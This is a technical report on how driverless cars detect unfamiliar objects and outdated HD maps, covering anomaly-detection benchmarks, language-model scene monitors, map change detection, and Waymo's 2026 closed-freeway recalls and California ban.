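The competency score multiplies the classifier's softmax confidence by the probability that the image is familiar. The method estimates that probability by comparing the image's reconstruction error with the errors on familiar images kept out of training. If softmax gives 0.95 but the image has only a 10% chance of being familiar, the score is about 0.10. A final adjustment makes the average score on familiar images match the classifier's accuracy on them.

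### Comparing the detectors

Researchers usually report two measures of how well a detector works. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

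Pohland and Tomlin tested detectors on three sets of images. In the first, the classifier was trained on images of an empty moon, and the unfamiliar images showed a moon with people living on it. In the second, it was trained on German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and above, and the unfamiliar sign was 20 km/h. In the third, it was trained on images of the woods and grass of a park, and the unfamiliar images showed the area around a pavilion. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier labelled correctly.

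| Detector | Moon | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.76, 100% | 0.94, 18% | 0.69, 100% |
| Energy | 0.75, 100% | 0.94, 18% | 0.67, 100% |
| Ensemble | 0.79, 100% | 0.90, 28% | 0.85, 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81, 58% | 0.78, 67% | 0.96, 27% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.87, 37% | 0.83, 45% | 0.97, 10% |
| PaRCE | 0.99, 8% | 0.94, 18% | 0.98, 3% |

The 100% entries occur because the classifier was almost fully confident about many of the unfamiliar images, so a threshold set to catch 95% of them also flagged every familiar one. Feature distance did much better in the park but worse on the speed signs. This is probably because a 20 km/h sign looks so similar to a 30 km/h sign that its features are close to familiar ones, and the best clue is the classifier's low confidence. PaRCE combines both kinds of evidence, which may be why it did well on all three sets,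 although it was no better than plain softmax on the speed signs.

### Finding the unfamiliar pixels

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel its own score, so the planner can locate the unfamiliar object, which it can't do from a single score for the whole image. The simplest version applies the maximum softmax method to each pixel. Some other versions reconstruct the street scene and look for places where the reconstruction differs from the original. Others train on street images into which researchers have pasted objects from other photographs.

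The best-known benchmark is *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), which keeps its labels private so that developers can't tune their methods to them. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web showing 26 types of object absent from the Cityscapes street dataset, such as animals and unusual vehicles. These objects can be anywhere in the image, and some are very large. The obstacle track has 327 photographs of roads in Germany and Switzerland with 31 types of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels, and only the road area counts towards the score.

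Scores on both tracks have risen quickly. Because anomalous pixels are rare, the main measure is average precision, which summarises how many of the flagged pixels are truly anomalous across all thresholds. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists an average precision of 49% on anomalies and 5% on obstacles for PEBAL, a 2022 method. The best figures are now 96.6% on anomalies, from LARAD, and 95.3% on obstacles, from MultiShiftSeg. The lowest FPR95 is 2.0% on the anomaly track, from UNO, and 0.05% on the obstacle track, from OoDDINO.

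These figures don't mean that the problem is nearly solved on the road. Chan and colleagues excluded another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather from their experiments because those images differed too much from the rest. Methods also rank differently from one benchmark to another. PixOOD has an average precision of 93.6% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which contains small obstacles on German streets, but its FPR95 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track is 54%. LARAD does far better on that track, but its average precision on Lost & Found is only 77.8%. Mu and colleagues attribute this lower score to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene when obstacles are tiny and isolated.

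The false-positive rate here is also a share of pixels, not of images, so at 2% a two-megapixel photograph of an ordinary street would contain about 40,000 wrongly flagged pixels. If they were all in one place, they would form a patch 200 pixels square, large enough to look like an obstacle, but they might be easy to filter out if they were scattered.

Anomaly detection with lidar is further behind. On Spotting the Unexpected, a benchmark for finding road anomalies in lidar points, *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) raised average precision from 27.5% to 35.7% by adding evidence from cameras. It also cut the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) from 34.9% to 10.6%, but that still left 20.6 million points to screen.

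Mu and colleagues also point out that most methods learn to look for unusual textures, because the objects pasted into their training images come from other photographs. This is a weakness because a traffic cone looks the same at the roadside, where it is harmless, and in the lane, where it may not be. For their own training set, they moved objects already in the Cityscapes images onto the road, producing over 6,000 images in which the position is wrong but the texture is ordinary. These images teach the network that cones don't belong in lanes, which helps with a stray cone. When a road crew has placed cones in a lane, the car also has to interpret what they mean.

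### Judging whether a scene makes sense

A traffic light on a lorry may look normal in every pixel. To detect that something is wrong, a monitor needs the general knowledge that working traffic lights don't travel along the road. Large language models learn much of this kind of knowledge from their training text. Elhafsi and colleagues used an object detector to turn camera images into short descriptions, such as a traffic light on a lorry, and twice a second asked a language model whether anything in the scene might cause the car to make a mistake.

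They tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on lorries, and strange objects such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, a method that estimates the object detector's epistemic uncertainty. They also tested how well each monitor caught the object detector's errors in ordinary scenes.

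| What the monitor should catch | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Traffic light on a lorry | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Strange object in the next lane | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| *False alarms in these tests* | *22%* | *7%* | *21%* |
| Error by the object detector | 9% | 80% | 39% |
| *False alarms in this test* | *42%* | *46%* | *55%* |

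The language model was best at detecting familiar objects in strange roles, but it caught fewer perception errors than random alarms would have. SCOD had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It still caught many of the lorries, partly because the object detector often failed to recognise the simulated vehicle, so the strange scene also contained a perception error. The Mahalanobis distance responded to things that looked different, which probably helped it detect the strange objects because the simulator drew them like cartoons.

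The scoring favours monitors that raise many alarms. The researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any point while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms separately at each check. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of catching an anomaly that stayed in view for five seconds, which is ten checks. Stronger evidence comes from a second run with perfect scene descriptions, in which the language model caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. Most of its mistakes in the first run therefore came from the object detector that supplied the descriptions.

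### A fast check that triggers a slower model

A model that reasons in words is too slow to check every frame. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason through a scene. The paper's design, AESOP, runs its slow reasoning stage only when a faster first stage raises an alarm.

The fast stage uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before deployment, the researchers store the embeddings of many ordinary scenes. While the vehicle moves, the system computes the embedding e of the current scene and compares it with each stored one, eᵢ:

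anomaly score = −max_i cosine similarity(e, eᵢ)

If the current scene closely matches even one stored scene, the score is low. The alarm threshold is the score that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below. This check ran about 20 times a second on a small onboard computer.

An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a large language model receives a description of the scene and chooses between continuing and one of several fallbacks. The planner assumes a maximum time for the answer and, while it waits, follows a path that keeps its chosen set of fallbacks available. In practice, the vehicle usually slows down. Sinha and colleagues prove that, if a feasible plan existed at the start and the answer arrives in time, the vehicle will reach whichever fallback the model chooses, but they don't prove that the choice will be right.

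In 500 simulated drone deliveries, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that ignored the delay and 15% for one that began planning a fallback only after detecting the danger. In the driving simulator, the best fast check caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate, but it was given perfect object labels. A version that worked directly from camera images, using the vision-language model CLIP, caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. When the stored scenes came only from other routes, the CLIP version's false-alarm rate rose to 57% because it flagged small differences in how an ordinary street looked.

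Later designs do the slow reasoning at a different time. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), large models do much of it in advance. During normal operation, they identify safe places to go and possible causes of failure, so the robot can plan quickly after an alarm. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, draws from such systems the general rule that checks running at the speed of the controls should use little computation and be fixed beforehand, while slower judgements can wait if the fast layer can tolerate the delay.

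*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a reasoning model fast enough to run all the time. This vision-language model, which takes images and text together, needed about half a second per check on a powerful desktop graphics card. On clips from British hazard-perception tests, it caught 77% of hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal stretches of video. Further compression reduced the share of hazards it caught to 11%, though the same compression had done no harm on still images.

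### 360 false alarms an hour

A car that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames produces about 360 false alarms an hour. Suppose the hour also contains one real anomaly, in view for five seconds, and the detector flags 95% of those 50 frames. Then only about 48 of its 407 alarms, or 12%, are correct. AESOP's threshold, which by design flags about 5% of ordinary scenes, would produce about 1,800 false alarms, and fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct.

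Test sets can hide this problem because they contain so many anomalies. Runwal and colleagues report that 82.8% of their model's alarms on still images of roads were correct, which they treat as meeting their 80% safety target. But 79% of those images showed damaged roads, and the model also flagged 38% of the undamaged ones. If only 1% of the images had shown damage, about 1% of the model's alarms would have been correct.

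Runwal and colleagues propose reducing false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row, but they did not test this. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would have one such run about every 28 hours. It would detect anomalies only 0.2 seconds later and miss a few more of them.

Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, however. A shadow that looks like an object in one frame will usually look like one in the next. Suppose that after each false alarm there is a 90% chance of another in the following frame. The 360 false alarms then come in about 36 episodes lasting one second on average. Each episode has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of lasting at least three frames, so the rule still leaves about 29 false alarms an hour. That is roughly 800 times as many as the independent calculation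 predicts. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, the rule would have to require 35 alarms in a row, by which time a car travelling at 50 km/h would have covered another 47 metres.

Combining frames removes brief errors such as sensor noise, but does little about errors with a lasting cause. Adding a second type of sensor can help more, because a shadow that causes a camera error has no physical shape for lidar to measure. If each sensor wrongly flagged 1% of frames independently, at 10 frames a second both would flag the same frame only 3.6 times an hour on average. But if both sensors must flag an anomaly, the system misses any that either sensor misses, and lidar detectors are still much less accurate than camera detectors.

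### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar things would flag harmless ones, such as a van with a strange paint scheme. It could also miss dangers that look much like the training data, such as a child running out between parked cars. A car that slows down for everything unfamiliar could be worse than one with no detector.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives some evidence for this objection. On 160 simulated routes, half of them with unusual events, a driving model had a success rate of 63.8%. The rate fell to 46.3% with a monitor that slowed the car when the model was uncertain, and to 48.8% with an adapted version of AESOP. *AutoAgent0* suggests that AESOP intervened so often that the car made too little progress. The paper's own system raised the rate to 83.8%. It looks for objects the driving model missed, checks each planned path against fixed rules, such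 as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and uses a vision-language model to suggest another manoeuvre only if every path fails.

The developers of the winning system made the comparison and adapted the rival method themselves. A car that waits too long also fails the route without hitting anything, so success rates don't directly measure safety. In a separate test, checking paths against the rules without a way to plan around the problem cut collisions from 0.45 to 0.10 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%.

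An alarm for an unfamiliar scene is a warning about the car's own reliability, not about danger. If the scene is unlike the training data, the car's other estimates are more likely to be wrong, including its estimate of how dangerous the scene is. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) found that an object detector generally performed worse the further an image's features were from those in its training data, though they tested this only on simulated images. This is a good reason to pay attention to alarms, but not enough to justify braking for every one.

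Sinha and colleagues accept that many anomalies are harmless, and use a slower stage, a language model, to decide which ones need a response. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered their drone's fast check, the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. On written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. It avoided most needless interventions, but would have continued as planned in about one in nine dangerous cases.

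It also helps to know where in the image the unfamiliar thing is. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024), a simulated lunar vehicle used a method called PaRCE to avoid astronauts and structures absent from its training images. PaRCE found unfamiliar regions by hiding one part of the image at a time, having a network fill it in, and measuring how much the result differed from the original.

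| Information used | Trials with a collision | Reached the goal in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 62% |
| Score for the whole image | 4% | 10% |
| Whole-image score and map of unfamiliar regions | 4% | 100% |

When the vehicle had only the whole-image score, it backed up and turned whenever the scene was unfamiliar, and it ran out of time in 90% of trials. When it also had the map, it could reject just the paths that crossed unfamiliar regions. A street is much harder than this simulated moon, where nothing else moved and the vehicle could safely treat every unfamiliar region as an obstacle.

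## How does the car notice that the road has changed?

Detectors of unfamiliar scenes compare what a car senses with its training data. They can easily miss lanes that were repainted a metre to the left overnight, because the new lines look like any other lane lines. To notice the change, the car needs an earlier record of the same place, which for most driverless taxis is the HD map.

### What the map supplies, and how an old one misleads

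An HD map has several layers. One stores the three-dimensional shape of kerbs, walls and poles, which the car matches against its lidar scans to work out where it is. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, while a good match reduces the error to ten or twenty centimetres. Another layer stores lane lines as chains of points and links each lane to those it leads into. A third holds rules such as speed limits and which signal applies to which lane. The map also covers what the sensors can't detect, such as the road behind a lorry or lane markings under snow.

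When a crew closes a lane, the stored map still shows it as a legal path, so the car's prediction and planning software may both treat it as open. If the crew has repainted the lines a metre to one side, a car that follows the stored lines will straddle two lanes. A new barrier can also make the car's estimate of its own position wrong. The software that matches sensor data to the map aligns the barrier with the old wall stored there by shifting the estimated position, so the rest of the map no longer lines up with the road.

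A map is also quick to edit, so it can help keep cars away from places they handle badly. For example, during its recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated the maps in all the affected cars while engineers were still developing a permanent remedy, according to a letter from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026).

### Aligning the map with the sensors

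Change detection starts with alignment, because the car can't compare a lane line with the line's stored position until it knows its own position and heading. If the estimated heading is wrong by half a degree, a stored line 100 metres ahead appears 0.87 metres out of place, about a quarter of a lane's width.

The software therefore has to judge each gap against the errors that could explain it. Suppose that a detected line is 0.6 metres from its stored position, and that the typical errors (standard deviations) are 0.1 metres for the map, 0.2 for the car's position and 0.2 for the sensor. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

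typical gap = √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 metres

The observed gap is twice that, and if the errors follow a bell curve, a gap at least this large occurs by chance about 5% of the time. On a road with hundreds of stored points, one such gap is weak evidence that the road has changed. The pattern of gaps is more informative, because a position error shifts every feature in a consistent way, while repainting a line moves the line but not the poles beside it.

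### Comparing them

Some systems check each sign or line stored in the map for a matching sensor detection, and each detection for a match in the map. If a stored sign has no match, someone may have removed it or a bus may be hiding it, so the software also has to work out whether the sensors had a clear view. *Simultaneous Localization and Map Change Update for the High Definition Map-Based Autonomous Driving Car* (Jo, Kim and Sunwoo, 2018) uses evidence theory, which lets a system assign some of its belief to "don't know" instead of dividing it all between "still there" and "gone".

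Other systems draw the stored map as an image and give it to a neural network together with the camera or lidar data. The network outputs the probability that the map doesn't match the sensor data. This avoids hand-written matching rules, but it needs examples of incorrect maps, which are rare.

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset for the task. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving, recorded by a self-driving fleet over more than nine months, and assembled recordings from six North American cities with over 7.8 million images. They still found too few real changes to train a network, so they created artificial ones by editing the stored maps. A few lines of code can delete a pedestrian crossing or move a lane line, so that the map no longer matches a real recording. Networks trained on these edits could also recognise real changes.

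Invented edits still differ from the changes that road crews make. *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) addresses this with a dataset that combines sensor data, the current map and a realistic out-of-date map of the same place. It breaks each large change into small edits to individual map elements, so a system has to find which elements changed and keep the rest unchanged. Knowing that the left lane line has moved is much more useful to a planner than a single probability that the scene has changed. Models trained on the dataset handled realistic changes better than models trained on cruder artificial ones.

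Work on repainted lines and crossings only partly covers roadworks. When a crew closes a lane with cones, the paint usually stays in place, so a system that compares painted lines with stored ones can find no change even though the lane is closed. The car has to recognise the cones, signs and arrow boards and treat them together as overriding the paint. Ghosh and colleagues (2024) found in *ROADWork* that general-purpose vision models did badly at this. Training a detector on their work-zone images raised average precision by 32.2 points, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from a lack of training examples.

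### Gathering evidence over time and across the fleet

A car can combine sightings with Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, each sighting multiplies the odds that the lane is closed by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(sighting if closed) / P(sighting if open)

Suppose the software reports a row of cones across the lane 90% of the time when the lane is closed and 0.5% of the time when it is open. A report of cones then multiplies the odds that the lane is closed by 180. The starting odds come from the map and how much the engineers trust it.

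| Starting chance of a closure | After 1 sighting | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 24% | 98% |

A car that gives too much weight to its map needs one more sighting to reach the same conclusion. If sightings come a second apart, a car moving at 105 km/h travels about 29 metres further in that time. The table's figures also apply only to independent sightings. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so real evidence builds up more slowly.

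The starting chance that the road has changed should depend on how long ago the map was last checked. If a stretch of road changes once every two years on average, at random times, the chance that it has changed is about 0.14% one day after the last check and 22% after six months. But roadworks don't start at random times. Many closures begin in the evening, so a road checked that afternoon is more likely to have changed by night than this calculation suggests.

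Data from other cars can provide a more independent check than neighbouring frames from one car. Different cars see the road from different positions and in different light, so their errors overlap less, although they still share any error that comes from running the same software. In *How to Keep HD Maps for Automated Driving Up To Date* (2020), Pannen, Liebner and colleagues combined data from many passes over the same road to find sections that had probably changed and rebuild the map there. In *The Waymo Driver Handbook* (2020), Waymo described cars that compare their sensor data with the onboard map, reroute when they find a change, and report it to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet.

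### Deciding which source to trust

When the map and the sensors disagree, the software can follow either one or choose a path that is safe whichever is right. For example, if the map shows an open lane but the camera shows what may be cones, staying out of the lane is safe either way, provided there is room.

A car should need much weaker evidence to drive cautiously than to edit the shared map. A car that slows down for a closure that isn't there loses a few seconds, but a false closure in the shared map diverts every car in the fleet, and a false reopening could send them all into a work zone. A 15% chance of a closure may therefore be enough for one car to change lanes, while the shared map stays as it is until more cars, or a person, confirm the closure.

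### Maps built while driving

A car can also draw its own map as it goes. Networks such as MapTR turn camera images into lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car, each represented as a chain of points. This map can't go out of date as a stored one can, but it has its own errors, and early networks of this kind didn't estimate how large those errors might be.

Gu, Song and colleagues (2024) added one in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*. For each coordinate of each point, their networks output a position μ and a scale b. These describe a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The network learns both numbers by minimising

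loss = |y − μ| / b + log(2b)

where y is the true coordinate. The two terms balance each other as they do in the loss for predicted variance. The estimated uncertainty tended to grow with distance and where other vehicles hid the road.

The smaller the scale b, the more seriously the car should take a mismatch with its stored map. Under a Laplace distribution, the chance of an error larger than d is exp(−d/b). If the car draws a lane line 0.6 metres from its stored position with b = 0.1 metres, the chance of an error larger than that is exp(−6), or 0.25%. With b = 0.5 metres, the chance is 30%, so the mismatch is little reason to doubt the stored map.

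Gu and colleagues instead used the uncertainty to forecast where other road users would go. They combined four online mapping methods with two forecasting networks and tested them on nuScenes. Giving the forecaster the uncertainty of each lane point improved its predictions by up to 15% and helped it learn up to 50% faster. In a second 2024 paper, *Accelerating Online Mapping and Behavior Prediction via Direct BEV Feature Attention*, they gave the forecaster the mapping network's internal features directly, which improved accuracy by up to 29%. That gain came from skipping the finished map, which leaves engineers less to inspect or compare with a stored map.

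*Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that the usefulness of map uncertainty depends on how the vehicle is moving, and its forecaster uses that uncertainty selectively. The paper also replaced separate uncertainties for the two coordinates with a covariance, which can describe a point whose position is well known across the lane but poorly known along it. Its best result was a 23.6% improvement over the previous leading method.

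These percentages all measure forecasts of movement, not whether a car notices a closed lane. A coned-off lane can have crisp lines, so b could be very small even if the car wrongly judged that it may drive there, because b covers only uncertainty about where the lines are.

The standard tests can also reward memorisation. Lilja, Fu and colleagues showed in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2024) that over 80% of the nuScenes validation and test samples were within five metres of a training sample, so a network could score well by recalling the layout of a street it had already seen. When the researchers kept the training and test areas apart, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision. A network that has memorised a street in effect contains a stored map, which has no date and can't easily be corrected.

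### Notice of planned roadworks

Road authorities know about many closures days ahead. In the United States, they can publish these closures in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the Department of Transportation supports. An entry gives the location, the start and end times and the lanes affected, and can include whether anyone has verified those times and positions. The format also covers connected equipment, such as arrow boards that report their own location.

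If 80% of the listed closures are in place at the listed time, the starting chance in the table above rises from 1 in 1,000 to 80% for a car that receives this data. A single sighting of cones then raises it to 99.9%. The car can also take another route before it gets near the works.

Roadwork feeds can't replace detection, because crews start late, finish early and move along the road, and emergency repairs don't appear in any schedule. Not every authority publishes a feed, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a road is open. A sensible rule is for the car to be more cautious where a feed lists roadwork and to keep its usual caution everywhere else.

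### Stored maps or fresh ones?

Designs differ in how much they rely on a stored map. Waymo's cars carry a detailed one. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, and in 2022 it described a network that identifies lanes and their connections with help from a much coarser road map. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, builds a detailed map from small summaries of the road that ordinary customers' cars send in, which makes frequent updates cheaper.

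A detailed map helps most where the sensors work poorly, such as at a junction with faded paint or when a lorry hides the road. It also gives the car an independent reference. If the car sees a gap in the kerb where the map shows none, it has a reason for doubt that it would not have without the map. But somebody has to survey every street and keep the survey current, and a car that relies on the survey too heavily will be slow to recognise that the road has changed. A car that relies less on a detailed map avoids that error and can drive in more places. However, it has to work out everything from what it can see, often in little time, and it has no stored record that could reveal a mistake in reading the lanes.

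The two designs are more alike than they seem from the debate about them. A map-based car needs good live perception for when the map is wrong, and networks that draw maps while driving do better when they are also given an old map. No public test has compared the same car's crashes with and without a detailed map. A coned-off lane is hard for both designs because the car has to recognise the closure and then obey it.

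### Waymo's closed freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to notice road changes in 2026. Waymo describes the first failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an NHTSA form that the manufacturer fills in. In Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them and entered freeway construction zones. The construction had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

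On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, who said that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

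Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns the cars and could send them new software, so none had to visit a garage. In the recall form it submitted to NHTSA on June 17, Waymo promised only software improvements and new operating procedures. It gave details in an amended version on July 2.

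The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, so it no longer had to confirm the zone first. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones, introduced measures to identify planned works, and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone anyway.

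Waymo started installing the update on June 16 and began resuming freeway driving on June 25. All its driverless cars had the software by June 29. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, so it may have been gradual.

### The entries resume

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Waymo's next recall filing, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026), citing the same filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

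Around the same time, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to November 5, which would put them among the earlier eight cars. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, puts it in the previous week, which would fit the three cars that entered a closure on November 9, after the software update. Whichever date is right, the update did not stop the problem, because three cars entered a closure after it.

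Potter and Rivers both report that, the day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police slow traffic in all lanes by driving in front of it. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. For a few minutes, a traffic break changes which parts of the road are open, and no stored map or roadwork feed would contain that change.

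On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing its cars without a driver on any of the state's freeways. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. According to KQED, the department stressed that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18. MyNewsLA reports that to return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

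Waymo told MyNewsLA that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway service in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on ordinary streets continued, at more than half a million trips a week. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

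Waymo filed the new closed-lane recall on November 19, along with a separate one over manual traffic control. Press reports differ on how many vehicles the closed-lane recall covers. Rivers gives 4,488, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. That matches the figure for the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, so it was probably carried over by mistake and 4,488 is the better number.

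Waymo told the press that the defect arises in unusual circumstances. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the meantime, the cars stay off freeways.

The incidents from April to November total 24. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, so a failure rate can't be calculated from this total. The gap between the June update and October 1 doesn't show that the update worked for three months, because freeway service may have been limited for some of that time, and Waymo's count may have begun on October 1.

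### Which step failed?

In Phoenix, the failure began before the cars reached the closure signs. The ramp closures were planned, but the cars still took the ramps. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned works, which suggests that information about the closures had not reached the cars or had not changed their routes. The cars then failed to recognise the signs. It is unclear from Waymo's filing whether the cameras missed the signs or the software detected them but misread their meaning.

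The Bay Area entries are harder to place because of the "and/or". An invented calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a planner gives a cost of 20 to staying in its lane near some hazard, and compares this with the cost of moving between the cones:

cost of moving = P(lane closed) × penalty for entering a closed lane

| | P(lane closed) | Penalty | Cost of moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
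| Closure recognised, penalty too low | 0.98 | 10 | 9.8 | Enters |
| Closure missed, penalty adequate | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | Enters |
| Both corrected | 0.98 | 200 | 196 | Stays out |

The first two cars behave identically when seen from the roadside. Neither better recognition nor a perfectly accurate change detector would have kept the first one out. Only a car's internal records could distinguish the two cases, and Waymo did not report in its June filing how many of the seven cars fit each cause. It left the form's separate field for describing the cause blank and did not identify the "other freeway hazards".

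The cars also failed after entering the construction zones. Waymo defined the June defect as both entering the zones and driving through them at speed. A car that misses the first cones passes more cones, and perhaps workers and parked machinery, all of which should raise its estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. Either that estimate stayed low, or it rose and the software had no suitable response. The June remedy addressed both possibilities, so we can't tell from it which occurred.

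For the autumn entries, Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the quotation to the DMV but links it to the recall filing. The description covers recognition and response, both of which Waymo had said the June software improved. The published accounts don't establish whether the same weakness remained after the update or a different layout of cones exposed a new one.

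Several cars also made the same error on the same day, five times in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. If the first car, or somebody watching it, had noticed the mistake, Waymo could have warned the others through the fleet sharing it described in 2020. The June filing doesn't give the times of the entries or the distances between them, so the later cars may have been too close behind for a warning to help. The Machine Record describes the three cars near Burlingame as entering on separate occasions, which would have left more time.

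## How should doubt change the way the car drives?

A car that suspects a hazard usually has to act before it can confirm one. It can keep its speed, ease off, change lanes or brake hard, and each of these costs something if the suspicion is wrong. The basic rule is to slow down when

P(hazard) × harm that slowing would prevent > cost of slowing

### How small a chance is worth slowing down for?

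Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian counts as a loss of $10 million. Easing off costs 5 cents in lost time and halves the expected harm. Braking hard prevents the collision but costs $50 on average, mainly because the car behind may hit this one. The table gives the expected loss from each action.

| Chance that a pedestrian is in the way | Keep speed | Ease off | Brake hard | Best action |
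|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $0.01 | $0.06 | $50 | Keep speed |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $5.05 | $50 | Ease off |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $50 | Brake hard |

Easing off becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.05 / 5,000,000, or 1 in 100 million. Hard braking becomes better than easing off at about 1 in 100,000. These thresholds are so low because a death is far worse than a short delay. A perception system that passes on only detections with a probability above 50% therefore discards most of the cases where the car should slow down.

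No perception system can reliably measure probabilities this small. The lowest calibration error in the nuScenes camera tests was 3%, which is 3,000 times larger than a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the software overestimates small risks, the car will slow down for almost everything. Slowing down for each of 500 parked cars on a trip would cost $25 at these prices. Planners therefore rarely apply the rule directly, and instead set a limit on risk or prepare for the worst plausible case.

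### Setting a limit on risk

A chance constraint tells the planner to find the cheapest plan whose probability of staying safe is high enough:

minimise cost, subject to P(safe) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the risk the engineers will tolerate. In their review of the field, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this constraint to the rest of the drive. They note that nobody can solve that problem exactly, because too many sequences of events are possible. Practical planners therefore look only a few seconds ahead and consider a limited number of outcomes.

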